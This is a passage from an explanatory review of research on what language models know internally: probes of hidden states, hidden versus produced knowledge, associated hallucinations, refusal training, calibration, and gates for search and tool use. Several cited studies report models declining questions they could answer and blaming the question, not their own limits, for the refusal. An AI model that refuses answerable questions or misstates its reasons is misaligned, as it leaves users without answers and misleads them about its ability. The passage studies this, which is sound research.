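The never-sampled answers also show that the probe learned more than which answers the model is likely to give. Otherwise, it would have ranked these answers near the bottom.

The precautions don't rule out that the probe may favour a certain style of answer. Every correct answer in the training set matched a database entry, while the wrong ones came from sampling at a setting that makes odd answers more common. The true answers the researchers added to the test also came from the database. The probe could therefore do somewhat better by favouring tidy names. Adding wrong names from the same database, such as other people's spouses, would show how much this helps it.

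*Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports a similar result for statistics about places and companies. A linear model fitted to a language model's hidden states, using a few dozen labelled examples, often estimated a statistic better than the language model's written answer did. The result held for models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, including one trained to reason. But the linear model might estimate a region's unemployment rate from other things the hidden states represent, such as the region's industries, even if the rate itself isn't stored there.

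### Recognising an answer is easier than producing it

Ranking the right answer first can take much less information than writing it. The counts for the marriage questions imply that the models produced more than 200 different candidates per question on average. Suppose a model has stored only that an actor's wife is Finnish. If just one candidate has a Finnish name, the model can rank that name first, and it would then have perfect knowledge under the definition. But it couldn't have produced the name from that information.

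In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on statements of invented facts, such as "A cure for Blue Striped Axzazari is Hoibalbali". The models learned to judge whether a proposed cure was right before they could name it themselves. When the researchers then trained them on unrelated facts, their ability to name the cure collapsed before their ability to judge it. A model that can recognize an answer but not produce it may therefore be at a normal stage of learning or forgetting the fact, rather than holding a complete answer that something is blocking.

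The gap also exists in much larger models. When asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right about 50% of the time. When given scores that a user might propose, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones. If these two kinds of error are independent, it would accept a correct score and reject a wrong one for the same game about 70% of the time.

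Accepting an answer is weaker evidence that a model knows it than ranking it first. When Davidson and colleagues trained their models on a changed fact, the models gave the new answer but often still accepted the old one. A yes-or-no test that offered only one of the two answers would count accepting it as a success, but the definition in *Inside-Out* requires the correct answer to score higher than the incorrect one.

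*RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's scores for producing answers with its scores for approving them, across all the candidate answers. Its training method narrowed the gap by 31.8% on average, so part of the gap seems to depend on training.

### Better ways to read the output

By definition, a model has hidden knowledge only if the probe beats every possible external score. Gekhman and colleagues compared the probe with three external scores, after rejecting scores that the model stated in words because they performed poorly. They also used one wording per question, although the definition requires all wordings. A better prompt might have narrowed the gap between the probe and the external scores, as P(True) did for Llama.

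The most direct criticism comes from Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*. They asked small models whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises, using 600 valid conclusions and 600 that they had made invalid with a small change. Qwen3 0.6B answered "yes" all 1,200 times, but a probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964.

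Most of that information was also in the output probabilities. The model always favoured "yes", but more strongly for valid conclusions, and the strength of this preference alone gave an AUROC of 0.887. Requiring a stronger preference before counting an answer as "yes" raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. The probe's advantage in AUROC was 0.076 for this model and only 0.008 for the 8-billion-parameter version. Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is present in the output probabilities but is missed because the decision threshold is badly placed.

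This explanation doesn't carry over directly to the *Inside-Out* results. P(True) already measures how strongly a model prefers "correct" to "incorrect", and the probe ranked answers better than P(True) did. Moving a threshold doesn't change how answers are ranked. Size alone doesn't remove the gap on factual questions either, since Gemma's gap was large at 9 billion parameters. The logic tests do show that a probe should have to beat the output probabilities, not just the written answer, before anyone calls the difference hidden.

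When Villuri and colleagues trained a probe on conclusions without their premises, it still reached an AUROC of 0.817, because many of the invalid conclusions looked implausible on their own. A similar control for factual probes could pair each candidate spouse or author with the wrong question and check whether the probe still scores the original question's true answer above the others. Another could run the same questions and answers through a different model and probe that model instead. Ashuach and colleagues made this kind of comparison, but their probes used only the question.

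Calderon and colleagues suggest that knowledge a model seems to hold only internally may depend on context, so the right prompt could bring it out. This fits their finding that models can encode a fact but fail to recall it. If they are right, an answer that never appears in 1,000 samples from one prompt might appear quickly with another.

### Answers that reasoning brings back

A model can improve its own context by reasoning. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B with reasoning switched on and off, so each model's stored knowledge was the same in both conditions. They sampled up to 100 answers per question and counted the questions with at least one correct answer. Reasoning raised this number for every model on each of two question sets, and nearly doubled it in some cases. Questions that needed several steps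 did not clearly benefit more than simple ones, so the gain seems to come mainly from better recall.

Part of the benefit of reasoning comes from extra computation. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. First-attempt accuracy was higher than with no reasoning, rising from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Real reasoning did even better over repeated attempts.

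The rest seems to come from recalling related facts. Asked to name the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, Gemini answered "Jitari Malla". With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and reached the right answer, Birendra. It also answered correctly with reasoning off when the researchers supplied the facts it had recalled, minus the statement that revealed the answer. Supplying filler text of similar length instead didn't help.

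This process can also lead a model to a wrong answer. On the harder question set, 41.4% of answers were right when every checked fact in the reasoning was correct, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Part of that difference arises because hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained between attempts at the same question.

Models trained to reason don't necessarily make full use of reasoning when recalling facts. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) found that telling such models to "think step-by-step" helped them recall facts, although they don't need this instruction for mathematics. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to factual questions improved recall further.

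But more reasoning doesn't always help. Davidson and colleagues found that raising the reasoning effort of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models didn't meaningfully change how often the models produced the right share price, game score or lottery number. The study compared different amounts of reasoning but didn't compare reasoning with none, and isolated numbers like these may have few related facts that could prompt recall.

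These results support the idea that models store some answers they don't immediately give, but they don't confirm that a probe can identify which ones. A direct test would take the 9% of questions where the model never sampled the probe's top-ranked answer, and check whether reasoning recovers those answers more often than answers the probe ranked low. *Thinking to Recall* doesn't provide this test because it uses the same four kinds of question but different models.

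### What "I don't know" can be honest about

Suppose one of these models says "I don't know" when asked who wrote a book, and the correct name never appears in its sampled answers. The reply is honest about what the model can produce, because any name it gave would almost certainly be wrong, but it may be false about what the model has stored. The probe's ranking would count the refusal as over-hedging, even though the model couldn't have given the answer.

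The Volvo question shows the opposite problem. Gemma would answer "BMW" about three quarters of the time, so its intrinsic confidence is fairly high and a faithful hedge would express only mild doubt. Yet the probe ranks "BMW" fifth out of six. Hedging that matches how consistently a model answers can therefore fail to reflect internal evidence against the answer.

But models can readily answer some of the questions they decline. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) describes questions on which models chose "Unknown" when the prompt offered it. With that option removed, they answered about 66% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. If they guessed whenever they didn't know, they knew the answer to about a third of these questions. When asked why they had declined, the models attributed this to the question rather than their own lack of ability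 at least 94.6% of the time.

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024) got a similar result in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* by preventing models from writing "unsure". On questions about the most common entities in one database, accuracy rose from 9.8% to 13.6% for Llama 3 8B and from 11.2% to 23.0% for Llama 3 70B. They also report that the right answer is usually among a model's 100 most likely next tokens. This is much weaker evidence because they count any token that shares three consecutive letters with the answer, so "ton" would count as a match for "Washington".

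A test can separate these cases by asking twice. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) first lets a model decline, then repeats the declined questions and tells the model it must answer. If most of the forced answers are wrong, the refusals were justified, at least under those conditions. Repeating the questions with reasoning switched on would show whether reasoning lets the model find the answers. A probe can then suggest which of the remaining failures to investigate, but its ranking alone isn't enough to count a refusal as wrong.

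## Does knowing an entity make the answers about it true?

A model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" is wrong about one of the people it knows best. An accurate estimate of its knowledge of Obama would still be high. The error comes from the strong association the model has learned between Obama and Chicago.

In a paper from October 2025, revised in 2026, Cheang and colleagues use this example to argue that hidden states reveal much less about truth than many researchers assume. They propose that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling something it has stored about an entity, not whether the result is true. If so, a probe could detect a made-up birthplace for the unknown Brenda Johnston, but not the false claim that Obama was born in Chicago.

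### Sorting errors by their dependence on the name

To test this, Cheang and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B the same 12,293 unfinished sentences about people in Wikidata, such as "The name of the father of [name] is". They tested only fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth, because these facts have one right answer and are hard to guess. The Obama sentence is only an illustration, since the test did not include birthplaces.

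Whenever a model answered wrongly, they blocked attention to the person's name and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. Their measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares the probabilities before blocking (*P*) and after it (*Q*) with the average of the two (*M*):

JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *P* log₂(*P* / *M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q* / *M*)

The divergence is 0 if blocking the name changes nothing, and 1 if the model switches to completely different tokens. Suppose "Chicago" has a probability of 80% when the model can use Obama's name and 20% when it can't. If we treat all other cities as a single alternative, the divergence is 0.28. If the probability of "Portland" for Brenda Johnston drops only from 30% to 20%, the divergence is 0.01.

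Cheang and colleagues call an error an *associated hallucination* if its divergence is above the average for correct answers, and an *unassociated hallucination* otherwise.

| | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated errors | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated errors | 7,381 | 7,655 |
| Share of errors that are associated | 16% | 14% |

Associated errors are much more common for famous people. In the group with the most Wikipedia page views, 52% of Llama's answers were correct, 14% were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors, so about 29% of the errors were associated. In the group with the fewest page views, about 1% of the errors were associated. Famous people probably come up more often in users' questions than in a random sample from Wikidata, so users may see a higher share of associated errors than the overall 16%.

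The cut-off behind these shares is strict. An error counts as associated only if it depends on the name more than the average correct answer does, a test that many correct answers would fail. A lower cut-off would reclassify some unassociated errors as associated.

### How associated errors resemble correct answers

In Llama, the hidden states at the person's name have about the same length for associated errors as for correct answers, but are about 5% shorter in layers 10 to 15 for unassociated errors. The middle layers also carry about as much information from the name to the end of the prompt for associated errors as for correct answers, but less for unassociated errors. Cheang and colleagues point out that these results conflict with a 2024 proposal by Yüksekgönül and colleagues to use strong attention to the name as a sign that an answer is correct.

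The hidden states at the end of the prompt show the same pattern. In the early layers, the hidden states for different people within a group have a cosine similarity of about 0.9. By layer 25, this has dropped to about 0.2 for correct answers and for associated errors, presumably because each hidden state now contains information about a different person. The hidden states for unassociated errors stay more similar, at about 0.5.

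Cheang and colleagues also calculated a silhouette score, which is near 0 when two groups overlap and 1 when they are completely separate. The score was 0.40 between correct answers and unassociated errors, but only 0.002 between correct answers and associated errors. However, two groups that overlap heavily overall can still differ along one direction, and probes are used to find such directions.

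### Detecting the two kinds of error

Cheang and colleagues trained probes to separate 1,000 correct answers from 1,000 errors of one kind, then tested them on another 200 of each. One probe used the same features as KEEN. The table compares these probes with simpler measures, including agreement among five sampled answers.

| AUROC for errors and correct answers | Llama 3, unassociated | Llama 3, associated | Mistral, unassociated | Mistral, associated |
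|---|---|---|---|---|
| KEEN's features | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Hidden state at the end of the prompt | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Page views | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| Agreement between answers | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.62 |

Every method detects unassociated errors well and associated errors poorly. The exact results for KEEN's features in Mistral are uncertain, because an appendix to the paper gives them as 0.89 and 0.59 and lists 0.81 and 0.57 for page views instead. With either pair of numbers, detection is much better for unassociated errors.

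At a moderate threshold, the best Llama probe caught 87% of unassociated errors and wrongly flagged about 8% of correct answers. For associated errors, it caught only 60% and wrongly flagged 32% of correct answers.

Despite these results, KEEN can still be useful for estimating average accuracy, since most errors in this dataset are unassociated. But the results limit what we can infer from a high score about a single answer, because the hidden states at the name are poor predictors of associated errors. Repeated sampling also predicts these errors poorly, so faithful hedging would miss many of them too.

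### Training a model to refuse each kind of error

If a model's internal states don't distinguish associated errors from correct answers, it should also be hard to train the model to refuse only when it would make such an error. Cheang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama on 1,000 questions it had answered correctly, paired with its original answers, and 1,000 it had answered wrongly, paired with refusals.

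After training on unassociated errors, the model refused 82% of new questions of the kind that had produced them. It refused only 28% of questions that had produced associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% for questions it had answered correctly. Training on associated errors instead raised the refusal rate for questions that had produced such errors only to 33%, and the model refused just 23.5% of questions that had produced unassociated errors.

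If the first kind of training produced the same refusal rates on all 12,293 questions, we estimate that the share of Llama's answers that are correct would rise from 29% to 51%. But the share of its errors that are associated errors would also rise, from 16% to 43%, and would be about 62% for the most popular people. Refusal training could make a model more reliable overall while making a larger share of its remaining errors hard to detect.

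### Is the overlap built into the definitions?

Cheang and colleagues define associated errors as wrong answers that depend strongly on the name. Correct answers also tend to depend strongly on it, so some of the similarity between the two groups follows from the definition. They acknowledge this for the attention results, but they also corrupted the hidden states at the name and at the end of the prompt. Both interventions affected associated errors about as much as correct answers, and Cheang and colleagues regard this as independent support.

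This reply is only partly convincing. Corrupting the name has much the same effect as blocking attention to it, since both deprive later tokens of the same information. We therefore expect an answer sensitive to one intervention to be sensitive to the other.

The probe results are a better reply. The definition requires associated errors to depend on the name, but it doesn't require their hidden states to otherwise match those of correct answers. If true and false answers differed along some clear direction, a probe trained on 1,000 examples of each should have found it. The best AUROC was 0.69, which is above chance but weak.

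The definition probably inflates the results for unassociated errors. Cheang and colleagues selected these errors for their weak dependence on the name, so a probe can detect them by that weak dependence. A fairer test would compare errors with correct answers that depend on the name to the same degree, at every level of dependence.

### Controlling the strength of an association

Another way to address the problem is to create the misleading associations deliberately. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) invented 20,000 people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and employer's city. They linked surnames to these attributes with a strength *ρ*. At *ρ* = 0.9, a person's surname determines their birth city 90% of the time, and the city is random otherwise. At *ρ* = 0, surnames are unrelated to the attributes.

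They trained small models on descriptions of half of these people and tested several ways to detect false answers, including output probabilities, attention and linear probes. Some methods worked well at *ρ* = 0, but all became much worse as *ρ* increased. The same happened when they taught the invented facts to SmolLM2, an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters.

Strong associations also undermined refusal training. As *ρ* increased, the models refused fewer questions about people they had never seen and recalled fewer facts about people they had seen. Increasing model size from 100 million to 1 billion parameters didn't help.

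Confidence based on a surname is sometimes reasonable. If 90% of people called Petrov come from one city, that city is usually the right guess for a new Petrov. The model needs such patterns to generalise, but the pattern doesn't show which Petrovs come from elsewhere. Wang and colleagues prove, in a simplified mathematical setting, that a learner must rely on such correlations to generalise well. If a learner only memorises its examples, its false answers are easy to detect, but it can barely generalise.

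For real models, they estimated the strength of an association from Wikipedia. If *A* is the set of articles that mention the entities in the question and *B* is the set that mention those in the model's answer, the overlap is

*J* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

For example, if one entity appears in 100 articles, the other in 50, and both in 30, the overlap is 30 ÷ 120, or 0.25. On SimpleQA, every detection method became less accurate as the overlap increased, both for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and for Qwen3-30B. On the 20% of questions with the highest overlap, most methods were barely better than guessing.

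Wang and colleagues could run fewer tests on GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3 because they used them through an interface that hides the models' internals. The models' stated confidence and the consistency of their answers both rose with the overlap. Part of this rise may be justified, since answers that often occur alongside the entity in the question are probably more likely to be correct. The poorer detection in the two open models is stronger evidence, because AUROC doesn't depend on how many answers are correct.

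### Familiarity and accuracy across model sizes

The gap between knowing an entity and answering truthfully also appears across model sizes. In Brzezinka's Bielik study, the familiarity signal was about equally strong at every size, while accuracy rose steeply as the models got larger.

| Bielik model | AUROC for famous and invented athletes | Fully correct, strict marking | Fully correct, lenient marking | Semantic entropy for famous athletes |
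|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.99 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 | 0.91 |
| 4.5B | 1.00 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 | 0.59 |
| 7B | 0.99 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 | 0.67 |
| 11B | 1.00 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 | 0.26 |

The familiarity signal therefore can't be a measure of accuracy. But the comparison doesn't show that familiarity stops growing with model size, because the test is so easy that even the smallest model scores near the maximum.

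The largest model gives much more consistent answers about famous athletes than the smallest, as the drop in semantic entropy shows. Brzezinka warns that even consistent answers can contain an invented detail.

A model can also know the relevant facts and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested models on 2,925 comparison questions about scientists, and separately on the two facts needed to answer each one. Models erred more often when they lacked one or both facts, but they still made some errors when they had answered both supporting questions correctly.

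### Is there any signal of truth?

If hidden states carry information about truth as well as familiarity, a probe should separate right from wrong answers about entities that a model knows. Brzezinka tested this on the 42 famous athletes. Under lenient marking, the 11-billion-parameter Bielik described 33 of them correctly in all five attempts and made at least one error about each of the other nine. A probe separated these two groups with an AUROC of 0.93.

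The score is high, but it depends on only nine athletes, and Brzezinka chose the best of many layers. Repeating the search with the labels shuffled once gave an AUROC of 0.74, and a single shuffle probably understates what chance can produce. The result was also inconsistent across models. In the smallest model, the two groups were nearly equal in size when athletes counted as correct if at least three of the five answers were right. The probe scored 0.58 there, below the 0.68 it reached with shuffled labels.

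Brzezinka calls the 0.93 suggestive rather than established. Even if it holds up, the nine athletes might be the least famous of the 42, and the probe might be detecting finer degrees of familiarity. Testing this would require many more athletes, matched for popularity.

Ferrando and colleagues looked for an internal sign of uncertainty in Gemma 2B, a chat model from the generation before Gemma 2. They asked about films, cities and songs, and left out questions the model refused. They then compared each SAE feature's activity just before correct answers with its activity just before wrong ones, using a *t*-statistic:

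*t* = (*m*₁ − *m*₂) / √(*s*₁² / *n*₁ + *s*₂² / *n*₂)

Here *m*₁ is the feature's average activity before correct answers, *s*₁ is its standard deviation and *n*₁ is the number of correct answers, while *m*₂, *s*₂ and *n*₂ are the same for wrong answers. A value far from zero means the two averages differ by more than ordinary variation would explain. To find a general feature, Ferrando and colleagues again ranked each feature by its weakest result across entity types.

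The best feature separated correct from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73 on questions not used to select it. It is also active on ordinary text about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation", so it plausibly signals uncertainty but not necessarily falsehood. The questions covered both known and unknown entities, so the feature could reach 0.73 by being more active for unknown ones. Testing it on associated errors would show whether it does more than separate known from unknown entities.

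Some models may also have a stronger signal than others. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compared how well probes of a model's hidden states and classifiers using only features of the question, such as its words and topic, predicted whether the model would answer correctly. For Qwen3-1.7B, hidden states improved accuracy by 3 percentage points or less on Kazei's own questions, which is within the noise. On 153 obscure questions, the probe did 2.5 points worse than the best question-based classifier.

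For Llama 3.2 3B, probes beat the question-based classifiers by 21 to 25 points on samples of PopQA and TriviaQA, another public set of factual questions. When Kazei trained the probes on one set of questions and tested them on another, they kept about 81% of their advantage over always guessing the more common result. Model size doesn't seem to explain the difference, since the margin differed by less than 2 points between Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. Kazei notes that Meta trained Llama 3 to refuse questions it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly. Kazei found no similar step in the reports on Qwen3 or Gemma.

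Kazei's results are compatible with hidden states mainly reflecting recall. A classifier given only the question has no direct measure of which names are familiar to Llama, so a good familiarity signal could produce much of the 21-to-25-point difference. Kazei did not separate associated errors from unassociated ones.

Popular misconceptions are a harder test, because a model may have seen the false answer many times. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite such answers, *PARALLAX* (2026) found that most methods based on internal activity did about as well as guessing. One that learns which changes between layers accompany errors reached an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.54 for the model's output probabilities. Cheang and colleagues found similar results for associated errors in Llama, where the best probe reached 0.69 and the probability of the answer reached 0.49.

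The best evidence for a truth signal is still the success of Gekhman and colleagues' hidden-knowledge probe, which familiarity alone can't explain. That probe read the hidden state after a proposed answer, whereas Cheang and colleagues' probes read it before the model had processed "Chicago" as part of the text. Some evidence that an answer is false may become available only after the model has processed the answer.

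### Detecting invented entities in long answers

A detector that reads a model's hidden states while the model writes can also check each name, date or citation as it appears. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built one in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. They asked models for long answers about people, court cases, scientific topics and other subjects, with as many specific details as possible. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web and marked which entities in the answers had support.

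The detector gives every token a probability of belonging to a false entity:

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

This formula has the same form as KEEN's, but *h* is now the hidden state from a late layer at a token the model has written. The score for an entity is the highest probability among its tokens, because an error may affect only a few of them. In "born in 2002", for example, only the final "02" may be wrong. A stronger version also trains LoRA adapters, which are small add-ons to the model's layers.

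| Method, for Llama 3.3 70B | AUROC, long answers | False entities caught at a 10% false-alarm rate | AUROC, short trivia answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.95 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 72% | 0.98 |

Suppose an answer mentions 60 entities, ten of them false. At these rates, the best probe would catch about seven of the false ones and wrongly flag five of the 50 true ones. That would help someone checking the answer, but Obeso and colleagues consider it too unreliable for high-stakes use.

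The labels also contain errors. A person who checked 50 entities agreed with Claude on 84% of them. When the researchers inserted known errors into passages from Wikipedia, Claude found 81% of the errors but marked 16% of the unchanged entities as false. The researchers also counted entities as false when the web search found too little information, which could train the probe to flag obscure entities even if they are real.

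The method is least suited to errors like the one about Obama, where Chicago is a real city but its stated relation to him is false. Obeso and colleagues say their approach can't reliably identify false relations between real entities, although Claude sometimes marked a whole phrase when it found one. They don't report separate results for invented names and false relations, so it's unclear how much of the 0.90 comes from invented names, which are easier to detect.

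Probes trained on one model detected false entities in another model's text almost as well as in their own model's, usually losing only 0.02 to 0.04 AUROC. Larger models made better detectors. A probe therefore doesn't need access to the process that produced the error. It may compare the text with what its own model knows. If so, it could flag "Chicago" as a false birthplace for Obama, provided its model knows the true one well enough.

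Probes of this kind can also help a model correct its answers. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used one probe to find the factual claims in Gemma 3 12B's long answers and another to judge whether each was false. The second probe had an AUROC of 0.94 in validation. In use, 85% of the claims it flagged were false, but it caught only 56% of the false claims.

When the probe flagged a claim, the system prompted Gemma to keep, retract or correct it. Prasad and colleagues trained the model for this with reinforcement learning, using two more probes to score its retractions and corrections. The system reduced false claims by 58%. Of those 58 points, 10 came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place and 13 from its corrections and retractions. The other 35 came from inserting the corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which seemed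 to make the rest of the answer more careful. The same Gemini 2.5 Pro setup provided the training labels and graded the results, so some of its labeling errors could recur in the evaluation.

Of the false claims the probe caught, the trained model properly corrected 22% and retracted another 36%. For the corrected claims, it could supply a true fact after writing a false one, as we might expect if some of the claims were associated errors. Sorting the caught claims by how much they depend on the entity's name would show whether the probe finds such errors or mostly finds claims about things the model barely knows.

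## Can the estimate decide when to answer, look up or abstain?

An estimate that misses many confident errors can still help decide what to do with a question. If a score is available before the model writes anything, a developer can use it to choose whether the model answers from memory, searches for a document first or says "I don't know". A rule for making this choice is a *gate*. The simplest gate has a single threshold. For example, the model might search whenever the score is below 0.6.

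### Searching only for obscure entities

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2023) introduced an early gate of this kind in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, the paper that created PopQA. It used Wikipedia page views instead of anything inside the model. They first tested what happens when a model always gets help, by adding the top paragraph from a Wikipedia search to every question. For a 2022 version of GPT-3, the results were:

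| | Right with the paragraph | Wrong with the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Right from memory | 24% | 10% |
| Wrong from memory | 17% | 49% |

Searching corrected GPT-3's answers to 17% of the questions but led it to wrong answers on another 10% that it could answer alone. The retrieved paragraph contained the right answer for only 14% of the questions that searching made worse, compared with 42% of all questions. Always searching gave about 41% accuracy, while choosing perfectly between searching and answering alone would give 51%.

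The gate triggers a search when an entity's page views are below a threshold, which Mallen and colleagues set separately for each kind of question. Separate thresholds matter because models can often guess some facts, such as the country a place is in, even for obscure entities. The best version reached 46.5%, 5.3 points above the best method without a gate. In that version, GPT-3 also generated its own background text, so the result isn't directly comparable with the 51%.

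Gating also cut the cost of running GPT-3 by up to half on PopQA, but by only 15% on another dataset with fewer popular entities. Small models gained little because they needed a search for almost every question.

### Gates that use the model's own signals

Page views are the same for every model, so later gates measure the model's own uncertainty. In *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025) ask a model whether it can answer a question accurately. Without letting it reply, they read the probability of "Yes" at each layer and at several tokens, then average these probabilities, giving the most weight to the last layer and token. If the average is below a threshold, the system searches or passes the question to a larger model.

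The method needs no training. On school mathematics problems with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it took 0.3 seconds per question, compared with 151.8 seconds for semantic entropy, and had a higher AUROC (0.67 compared with 0.60). A simpler measure, the probability of the finished answer, has an AUROC of 0.69 in Chen and colleagues' table, although they describe their own method's AUROC as the best in this comparison.

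Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues (2025) compared 35 gates in *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, using Llama 3.1 8B and 500 questions from each of six datasets. Simple uncertainty measures did about as well as complicated systems that call the model many times. The table shows accuracy for one of the simple methods, which has the model write an answer and searches if the model was too uncertain about any token.

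| Dataset | Never search | Always search | Search when uncertain | Searches per question with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.6% | 61.0% | 65.0% | 0.22 |
| Natural Questions | 44.6% | 49.6% | 50.6% | 0.73 |
| SQuAD | 17.6% | 31.2% | 31.2% | 1.00 |

With 500 questions, a lead of one or two points could be chance. The saving in searches is clearer, but it depends on how many questions the model can answer without searching. Llama could answer most of the TriviaQA questions, so the gate could skip most searches. On SQuAD, where Llama could answer few questions, the gate triggered a search every time. SeaKR, a system that uses the model's internal states, was good at identifying which single-fact questions Llama could answer, but did worse when a question combined several facts.

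A kind of signal that works in one model can fail in another. *L-RAG* (2026) searches when the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities is high. It reached 78.2% accuracy, compared with 77.8% for always searching, and made 8% fewer searches. But *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) found that in three of four families of small models, this entropy was below 0.001 bits for right and wrong answers alike, so a threshold couldn't tell them apart. *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) also warns that a classifier trained to decide when to search for one model may not work for another with different knowledge.

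### When an agent should use a tool

An *agent* is a model that can take actions such as running a search or using a calculator. Agents often search for things they already know. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*. They had six open models attempt 900 training tasks without tools. For each model, they trained a probe on the hidden state before the answer to predict which tasks the model would fail. On 2,250 new tasks, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96.

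They then used the probe to choose an opening sentence for the model's reply, either one about solving the task directly or one about needing a tool, and the model continued from there. Tool calls fell by 38%, and accuracy fell by 1.7 points. Telling the models that tools were expensive cut about as many calls but lowered accuracy by 8.4 points, because the models also skipped calls they needed. On a separate benchmark of realistic searches, the probe cut search calls by up to 56% without reducing accuracy.

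Only a third of the main tasks test knowledge, and the hard knowledge tasks ask about invented entities and events, which probes detect easily. Across all tasks of medium difficulty, where the models sometimes succeed unaided, the AUROC was 0.83 to 0.91.

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*. They counted a search as unnecessary only if the model answered correctly in all ten attempts without one. Four models made the wrong choice about whether to search on 31% to 42% of TruthfulQA questions. The need to search was also harder to read from hidden states than the need for a calculator in arithmetic, perhaps because a long sum looks hard, while a question about an obscure fact often doesn't.

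When Cheng and colleagues used a probe to force or block searches, wrong choices about whether to search fell from 30% to 20% for Qwen3-8B and from 29% to 16% for Llama 3.1 8B. Never searching would achieve part of this gain, since their counts imply that it would be the wrong choice for only about 26% of questions for Qwen and 28% for Llama. They also didn't measure whether the answers improved, and a search can make an answer worse, as it did for GPT-3.

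In longer tasks, an agent has to decide after every search whether to search again or answer. At each step, *MetaRAG* (2026) probes whether the model believes it can answer, and compares this with whether it searches or answers. Training can then discourage needless searches and premature answers.

### Why a good ranking isn't enough

A gate also needs the right threshold. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point, a wrong answer costs *c* points and "I don't know" scores 0. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering has an expected value of *p* − (1 − *p*) × *c*, so the model should answer when

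*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

If a wrong answer costs 3 points, the threshold is 0.75. But that threshold works only if the score is calibrated.

A score that correlates with accuracy isn't guaranteed to be a good guide to when the model should answer. Suppose a model answers 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of questions about five films correctly, and the films' scores are 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The correlation is 1, but every score is 0.4 too high. If the model answered only when the score was above 0.75, it would answer questions about the last two films and get at least half of them wrong. KEEN's scores are instead too high for little-known entities and too low for well-known ones.

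*Expected calibration error*, or ECE, measures how far scores are from actual accuracy. We sort the questions into bins by score, find the gap between average score and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

ECE = Σ (questions in bin ÷ all questions) × |accuracy in bin − average score in bin|

For example, suppose 20 of 100 questions have scores between 0.7 and 0.8, with an average of 0.75, and the model answers 11 of them correctly. The accuracy is 0.55, a gap of 0.20 from the average score, so this bin adds 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.04 to the ECE.

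Chen and colleagues' results show that the method that ranks questions best can be poorly calibrated. For the Qwen model on TriviaQA, their weighted average had an AUROC of 0.72 and an ECE of 0.265. A plain average of the same probabilities ranked the questions less well, with an AUROC of 0.67, but its ECE was only 0.035.

Developers can often correct the scale afterwards. *Platt scaling*, which John Platt proposed in 1999, passes each score *s* through a sigmoid with two adjustable numbers:

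corrected score = σ(*a* × *s* + *b*)

We choose *a* and *b* to fit a set of questions on which we know whether the model was right. For the five films, *a* = 5.5 and *b* = −4.9 would turn scores of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 into 0.10, 0.26 and 0.51, close to the true accuracies of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. As long as *a* is positive, the scores stay in the same order, so Platt scaling can fix a threshold but can't make the scores separate right answers from wrong ones any better.

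### Judging a gate at every threshold

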